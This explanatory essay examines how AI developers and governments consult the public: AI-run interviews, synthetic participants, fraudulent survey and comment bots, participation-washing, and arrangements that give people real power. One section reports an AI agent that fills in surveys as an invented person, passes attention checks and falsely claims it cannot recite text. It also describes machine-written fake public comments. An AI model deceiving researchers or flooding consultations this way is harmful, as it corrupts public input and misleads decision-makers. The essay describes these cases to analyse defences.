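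The interviewer asked everyone the same questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories and picked out quotations, which staff checked for identifying details. The follow-up questions seem to have been worthwhile, because many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned cooking with their mother or collecting a child from school only when the interviewer asked what they hoped productivity would lead to.

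The most common wish was to do better work (19 per cent), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27 per cent). About 22 per cent worried about jobs and the economy, and 67 per cent had a positive view of AI overall. These figures describe people who use Claude and chose to talk to it. Only 4 per cent raised rights over data and creative work, and only 4 per cent raised environmental costs. Illustrators or people who live beside data centres might have raised these concerns more often. Anthropic acknowledges that active users are likely to be more positive, and that asking about hopes before fears may have influenced the answers. People may also be politer about a product when it is asking the questions, or franker because no human is listening, and the study provides no way to tell which.

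The larger problem is that Anthropic did not ask about a decision. It gave participants no proposal or options and did not say what their answers could change. For example, 11.7 per cent worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8 per cent that it is too agreeable and encourages delusions, but a developer who wanted to change how readily Claude contradicts people would still have to describe the choice and ask both groups what they would accept. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude and which questions it studies next, but it names no resulting change to the model.

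That makes the project good research but a poor example of consultation. The method could still be used in a real consultation. For instance, OpenAI could have used an AI interviewer before it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Interviews at this scale are also valuable data. Anthropic had told participants it would use their responses for research, and in April 2026 it reused the interviews for a second study, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine the answers with summaries of how people use Claude and share them with outside researchers or journalists, in line with the choices people make during the session. It may also email participants the findings, which few organisers of large surveys do.

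### How researchers make synthetic participants

Researchers can also use an interview transcript to imitate the person interviewed. A synthetic participant is a language model instructed to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. The simplest instructions contain only a line of demographic facts, such as "a 67-year-old retired nurse in Ohio who votes Republican". Better ones include a long description, the person's earlier survey answers or a full interview. The researcher then asks a new question and records the model's answer as if the person had given it.

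The best-known success is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Park, Zou and colleagues. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to GPT-4o and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

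The synthetic participants matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85 per cent, the number most reports of the study quoted. This fairly allows for people's inconsistency, but it doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the answers were right. Versions given only demographic facts reached 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interviews helped considerably. The synthetic participants were worse at predicting how people would behave in games with real money.

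Predicting averages seems easier than predicting individuals. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones (1 would be a perfect match). Such predictions could help an organiser decide which of several wordings to test on people.

Other results are much worse. In 2025 Peng, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. The twins' answers varied less than the people's and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, who are usually the easiest to reach.

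The two kinds of result are compatible because many survey questions have a popular answer, and a model can often be right by choosing it. The correlation is a harder test because it depends on how well the model predicts who differs from the average and in which direction, which is what someone running a consultation needs to know.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) explain in *Nature Machine Intelligence* why models may misrepresent groups of people. Because writers rarely state their identity, much of what a model learns about blind people, for example, comes from sighted people writing about them. Training also rewards likely answers, which makes members of a group sound more alike than they are. The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and found both problems. Some of the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined a group would say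 than to what its members said. Varying the prompts and increasing the randomness of the output reduced the problems but did not remove them.

GPT-4o made this kind of mistake when it required a red band on every guide cane, and ten blind participants were enough to reveal it.

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well imitate people better. An organiser who wants to rely on a current model should first test it on the groups and questions concerned, which means asking some of those people. Even a model that has done well on established topics may fail on a new proposal, because its training data contains no one's reaction to the proposal.

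### Would a perfect imitation be enough?

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed research proposals and commercial products that would replace human participants with language models. The stated benefits were saving money and time, increasing diversity and protecting people from harmful tasks. The paper argues that replacing people conflicts with the purposes of involving them, which include representation, inclusion and understanding. Better models can't remove this conflict. A simulation can't consent or refuse to take part, or object that the organiser has asked the wrong question, and nobody has authorised it to speak for the people it replaces.

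This argument has little force against a designer who uses synthetic participants to find confusing questions before a survey, since nobody claims the simulation represents anyone. It is much stronger against a city that simulates 500 benefit claimants and announces that it has consulted them. Even if every simulated answer were correct, the city would have learned what claimants think without telling them it was about to make a decision. They could not have prepared a case, changed their minds after talking to one another, or complained that the city ignored them.

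A perfect simulation might satisfy the substantive reason, one of Fiorino's three for involving the public, because the city would get the information. It would not satisfy the normative reason, that people are entitled to a say, because correctly predicting what they would have said does not give them one.

Using a model in place of people is easiest to justify when the task would hurt them. In a red-teaming exercise, for example, a model could write the first hundred insults, and members of the group the insults target could then judge a few of the chatbot's replies. Wang and colleagues also accept that the benefits may sometimes outweigh the harms, especially if the model supplements people instead of replacing them.

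### Machines that answer in secret

Researchers may also receive synthetic answers without knowing it. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that fills in online surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, takes a plausible time to read each page, and makes and corrects typing errors. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. Some questions were meant to catch machines by asking for something most people can't do, such as reciting part of the American constitution word for word. The agent falsely answered that it couldn't do it.

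Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. Each response would have cost about five cents. The calculation shows how vulnerable close polls are, but it doesn't show whether anyone has manipulated one this way or how many AI agents are already answering surveys.

Open consultations are an easier target for fraud because anyone can reply, often as many times as they like. Large-scale fraud was possible without generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted millions of comments supporting repeal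 in the names of real people without their consent, and a college student had used software to submit 7.7 million opposing it.

Those comments relied heavily on repeated or recombined text, which investigators can detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that a language model can write comments without such repetition. Weiss submitted 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes, more than half of all those received. In a test, people did no better than guessing at telling them from genuine comments. Weiss then told the agency, which removed the fake comments.

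In a less clear case from 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against rules to phase out gas heaters, and its board narrowly rejected the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns. When staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written anything. This doesn't show how many of the other comments were genuine, or whether the comments decided the vote.

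Many people also use AI openly and honestly to write a comment. A British service called Objector offers to find grounds for opposing a neighbour's planning application and to draft the letter. A carer who has never written to a ministry, or who doesn't write English well, may benefit most from such help. An organiser therefore has to stop invented people without shutting out real people who used a chatbot, and most defences do this badly:

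| Defence | What it stops | What it costs genuine respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks and puzzles | Simple bots and careless people, but not Westwood's agent | Time, and difficulty for some disabled people |
| Software that detects AI-written text | Some unedited machine text | False accusations, and a penalty for using AI to translate |
| Confirmation by email or phone | Bulk replies from invented addresses | Trouble for people without their own phone or account |
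| Identity documents | Most invented people | Anonymity, and exclusion of people without papers |
| A single-use code sent by post | Repeated replies and replies from elsewhere | Delay, and exclusion of homeless people and those who have just moved |

AI detectors can very often mistake human writing for AI writing. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61 per cent as AI-written. Newer detectors are probably better, but an organiser who deletes replies based on their scores still risks removing migrants' comments first. Identity checks are just as risky in consultations about immigration or policing, because the people with the most to say also have the strongest reasons to withhold their names.

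The right defence depends on the organiser's purpose. To estimate public opinion, the organiser should invite a random sample by post and accept one answer per invitation code. To find good arguments, the organiser can leave the consultation open and ignore how many replies make each argument, since 20,000 copies of an argument contain no more reasons than one copy. A sound objection deserves a reply even if a chatbot drafted it.

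Personal testimony is different, because a claimant's account of a wrongful overpayment is evidence only if the events it describes happened. If such accounts will influence the decision, an official or a trusted charity should phone some of the people who sent them. The charity can confirm that a person exists without giving officials their name.

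## Does consultation give affected people any power over the decision?

An organiser can check that every respondent is real, read all the replies and still do what it had already planned. Critics think this can make consultation worse than useless, because the organiser can answer objections by pointing to the people it heard. Others reply that elected governments, experts or companies should decide and outsiders should only advise.

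### The charge of participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn AI researchers against participation-washing, in which participants lend legitimacy to a decision they could not influence. They note that people already take part in AI through work such as labeling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often without pay and without knowing that they are improving a product. Consultation is usually a short project, and the designers continue alone once it ends. Sloane and colleagues would prefer long partnerships that benefit both sides, but doubt that companies can manage them.

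One worry about consultation comes partly from town planning. Where a city requires a workshop with residents before it grants a permit, experts can hold the workshop, ignore what residents say and still get the permit. AI adds a problem of scale, because a developer profits by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, but consultation has to start again in each place. The developer may therefore consult people while the product is new and later sell it to others who had no say.

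*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces co-optation back to colonial government. In the 1920s Britain ruled African colonies through local chiefs, which made foreign rule look like local rule. Birhane and colleagues see a risk of co-optation in AI even when participants run a project themselves. In one such project, more than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries organised online to build machine translation for African languages, and they voted on their own agendas. But they share their data and tools, so a company could use these to improve a commercial product and give nothing back. Six of the paper's seven researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, so this warning came largely from inside the industry.

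People who are consulted can sometimes change a decision even when they have no authority over it. Nobody who answered the British consultation on copyright had a vote, yet the government dropped its preferred option. The argument that consultation legitimises decisions already taken therefore goes too far in claiming that participants without authority cannot change the decision. It also depends on a second claim, that the public accepts the decision more readily because participants were consulted.

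There is little evidence for the second claim. Groves and colleagues found that AI companies had no incentive to be open about their use of participation, and a company can hardly gain legitimacy from consultation it doesn't publicise. Most of the practitioners Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed also wanted a better product rather than public trust. In Canada, the government's consultation provoked a boycott. A consultation that looks like a sham may reduce the organiser's legitimacy, although a more skilful sham might not cause a scandal.

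In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) describe a related risk they call "legitimacy before protection", in which a public plan might build trust before anyone affected has a way to get a mistake corrected. They studied North Carolina, where state agencies must keep records of the AI they use, but the specific procedures for challenging an AI-influenced decision are still advisory. They present the risk as a hypothesis and name milestones for testing it, since nobody yet knows whether people trust the state more because of its plan.

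### Who gains when a model represents people better?

Participants can influence a model and still gain little from it. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of cultural objects so that a company's image generator will depict them correctly. The company pays her once and can then charge for the better model, including to other Vietnamese people, some of whom lack a reliable internet connection. Accurate pictures may reach millions of people through advertising without improving anyone's income or political influence. They could do harm if a textbook publisher stops hiring Vietnamese advisers because it can generate the pictures itself, or if someone uses the model to impersonate members of the community.

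The premise about payment is realistic, since companies normally pay for an answer once and can reuse it. The paywall is a weaker point, because many companies offer free versions of their models. Better pictures help a community if its members want them, and the blind participants in the image workshops did want them for their campaigns. Advisers could plausibly lose work, but an invented case cannot show how often this happens.

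Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their case is speculative, and they don't want such projects to stop. Their argument shows that a company should not recruit people by promising benefits to their community when it can guarantee only the fee. It doesn't prove exploitation, because an exchange can be fair even if the employer gains more than the worker.

### What the reviews of participatory projects found

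*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on participants' authority. The researchers analysed 80 research articles that described designing an AI system with stakeholders, and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. They placed the projects on a scale that runs from consulting stakeholders to including them, collaborating with them and, finally, letting them own the process.

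| What stakeholders could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, for example its objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought two hours was better than nothing. Others blamed deadlines, funding and targets set by management. None of the projects involved stakeholders early on in deciding how participation would work.

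The zero in the last row may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues chose their sample. They included only articles about designing an AI system, so a project that stopped because residents rejected AI would probably not have qualified. The low figures for scope and models are harder to explain this way. But the sample consists of published research, much of it academic, so it cannot show what share of companies' consultations affected a decision.

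*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and similarly found that most of it informed or consulted people rather than forming partnerships with them or delegating control. It also found that many papers made it hard to tell how much power participants had. Readers can therefore learn little about participants' power from the word "participatory" in an abstract.

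Later work often repeats these findings instead of adding to them. A researcher's essay on the OECD's AI website, *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a "recent review" of 80 initiatives that appears to be the one by Delgado and colleagues. *The Right to AI* (2025) also relies on earlier studies for its claim that most AI practice rises no higher than informing or consultation.

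People who are not invited to a consultation have no power over the decision, however much authority the participants receive. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 projects. Researchers usually did the recruiting, and they mostly recruited the system's future users or people who labelled its data. One project to build a tool for hospital staff left out patients because they were less directly connected to it.

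Mushkani's catalogue of 131 projects shows that some projects give affected people more authority, mostly in public-interest settings, but not that such projects have become common. It classes 39 projects as led by communities and 22 as participatory governance, but only 6 as public consultation. These results differ from those of the older reviews mainly because Mushkani required a documented way for people to influence decisions and excluded ordinary user testing, which removed many weak exercises before the count.

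### The case for leaving the decision to others

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) supports democratic governance of AI but opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about it. Participation takes time and money and can lead to less well-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. States need democratic approval because they coerce people, for instance by making them pay taxes. Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new coercion of this kind. If a judge relies on a risk score, it is still the court that coerces people, and a democracy already has ways to control its courts. Public participation in designing the score would duplicate those controls.

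Another reason to leave the decision with the organiser is that it can be held responsible for the result. A developer that releases a dangerous model can lose customers and be held liable in court, and voters can remove a government, but a panel that votes for looser rules on medical advice faces no similar consequences. Its members might also have to decide without the facts, because a company can't safely publish the exact prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The company may also have to fix such a fault within hours. Birhane and colleagues, who want more participation, agree that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

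Nor does advice need legal force to be useful, as Arnstein's Denver planners found when residents corrected them about the local shopkeepers.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, answer that AI does coerce people, because banks, hospitals and courts use it and nobody can live normally without them. They don't think everyone must take part, but they want representative groups to have real power, backed by law. Their definition of coercion is too broad, though, because it also covers the electricity grid, which nobody can easily opt out of. People generally conclude that a public authority should regulate the grid, which is close to Himmelreich's own position, and few think customers should help to design it.

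A better reply is that the institutions Himmelreich relies on are often missing or late. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, and a company answers to its customers and shareholders, not to a job applicant rejected by a customer's system. Until a regulator acts, a company with no other outside check will in practice decide alone. Urgency and secrecy also justify skipping consultation on fewer decisions than companies may suggest. A developer can fix a dangerous fault immediately and still spend two months consulting people about sexual content.

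Sceptics and supporters of democratizing AI are partly arguing about different things. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but notes that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. It could mean that a parliament sets the rules or that patients help to design a chatbot, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

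### OpenAI's advisers and the adult mode

OpenAI's dispute with its own advisers shows what an expert body without authority can do. On 14 October 2025 the company announced a council of eight specialists to advise it, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The same day, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

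In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode". The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the members unanimously opposed it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead. The second fear had some basis, because at one point the age-checking system classified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

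In late March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely, and that staff and investors had also raised concerns. The council may have contributed to that decision, but its unanimous opposition in January had not been enough to stop the plan. The public learned of the objection from a newspaper two months later. If OpenAI had been obliged to publish the council's advice and its own reply, parents and users could have judged the reasons while the plan was still under consideration.

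The case also shows why it is hard to decide whose advice should bind a company. Many participants in OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec had supported erotica for consenting adults, while all eight experts opposed the adult mode. Giving either group a veto would have overruled the other. Neither group specifically represented the families of people who had died after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

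### Arrangements that give people more than a hearing

| Arrangement | Who is or would be bound | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The organiser, but only to give reasons | Yes, governments and Meta |
| Democracy Levels | Nobody, because it only measures how far power has moved | Yes, to classify company experiments |
| Consent assembly | Developers, if a law required it, and everyone the assembly represents | Not for AI training |
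| Community control of data | Anyone who wants to use the data | Yes, Māori speakers in New Zealand |
| Collective agreement | The employers that sign it | Yes, in film, television and journalism |
| Local ballot | Local authorities and builders, depending on the measure | Yes, on data centres |

Requiring decision-makers to respond to comments is the smallest step up from ordinary consultation. American agencies that make binding regulations must answer significant comments, and a court can overturn a rule if they don't. Meta voluntarily accepted a similar duty to its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, but Meta must reply publicly within 60 days. In February 2024 the board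 called Meta's rules on manipulated videos incoherent, and in April Meta announced that it would label more AI-generated content. In January 2025, however, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, which the board later criticised as a hasty departure from normal procedure.

A duty to respond works best if someone outside the organisation can enforce it. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an agency's duty from a right a person can invoke. A North Carolina document tells state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also says that it creates no enforceable right. A company's promise to answer its critics would have the same weakness unless users could take complaints to a regulator or a court.

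*Democratic AI is Possible* (Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Democracy Levels framework, which describes how much decision-making power has passed from a single authority to a democratic process. At the lower levels, the process only informs the authority's decision. An article in Tech Policy Press places a few early experiments by companies at these levels. It also mentions the permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris, which can propose legislation and monitor city policies, and could in principle take up the city's use of AI. A company that used the framework would have to say, before recruiting anyone, whether it was asking for advice or handing over part of the decision, though the framework itself gives nobody power.

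#### Consent by assembly

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose consent assemblies, which would let people collectively refuse the use of their data. They argue that individual consent has failed because few people read the notices, one person's data often reveals something about others, and nobody can foresee every later use, such as training a generative model. Members of an assembly would be randomly selected to resemble the affected population. They would hear from the different sides, discuss the proposal, and grant consent, refuse it or attach conditions on everyone's behalf.

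The proposal to let an assembly give or refuse consent for others suits training data better than asking each person through a website banner, because no developer can contact everyone who posted on a forum in 2007. A refusal would protect even people who had never heard of the developer, but a grant is more troubling because it would also bind a novelist who would have refused. Individuals could be allowed to opt out even after the assembly had agreed. Under the GDPR, consent has to express the individual's own wishes, so an assembly could not give it for others unless the law changed.

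Kyi and colleagues developed the idea through invented scenarios, and nobody has yet tested it on a developer. The power of assemblies on other subjects has depended on what happened to their recommendations. In Ireland, assembly recommendations on same-sex marriage and abortion led to referendums, which decided both issues. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some of them.

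Some communities control their data directly. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech recognition. As Birhane and colleagues describe, they refused to give the recordings to outside companies and insisted that any technology built from the recordings primarily benefit Māori people. This gives them a power that Thuy lacks, because developers have to ask them for the recordings. Such control doesn't help people whose writing is already in a training set.

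Affected people have a harder time keeping control after a system is released. The essay on the OECD's website describes a crisis-reporting system that researchers are building with partners in Malawi. Community councils are meant to oversee its data, model updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payment for the councils already cost more than typical AI budgets allow, and the system would still need that money every year.

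#### Bargaining over AI

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won its first detailed rules on generative AI through a 148-day strike in 2023. Under the agreement, studios cannot count AI output as a writer's work, which protects writers' credits and pay. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI, and they must disclose when any material they give a writer was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

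The guild could win these terms because productions stopped without its members. On the ladder, this counts as a partnership, since neither side could rewrite the contract alone. But the agreement binds the studios that signed it, not the developers of the models. The guild also did not win a ban on training models with members' scripts, and only reserved the right to argue that such training is unlawful. The contract ran until May 2026, when writers had to bargain again.

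Many affected people cannot bargain this way. Freelance illustrators have no common employer, and in the United States they may break antitrust law if they agree on prices. Benefit claimants have no labour to withhold. Bargaining gives the most power to people an organisation already needs, and they may not be the people AI could hurt most.

#### Voting on data centres

People who live near a data centre have no contract with its owner and no role in its design, but some have been able to vote on data centre construction. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided various local measures to restrict it, and the industry lost nearly all of these votes. Opponents of the data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

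In these votes, affected people who don't use AI had the same say as its most enthusiastic users. Residents did not have to persuade a company that their objections were reasonable. Where a result is binding, they hold something close to a veto, which Arnstein would place on the seventh rung of her ladder.

However, voters in a ballot can only accept or reject the measure in front of them. They can't make their approval conditional on the builder recycling its water or paying for a new power line. People outside the town may share its electricity grid but have no vote, and a rejected company may build in the next county. The measures also covered only the buildings and left companies free to decide how to train the models inside them.
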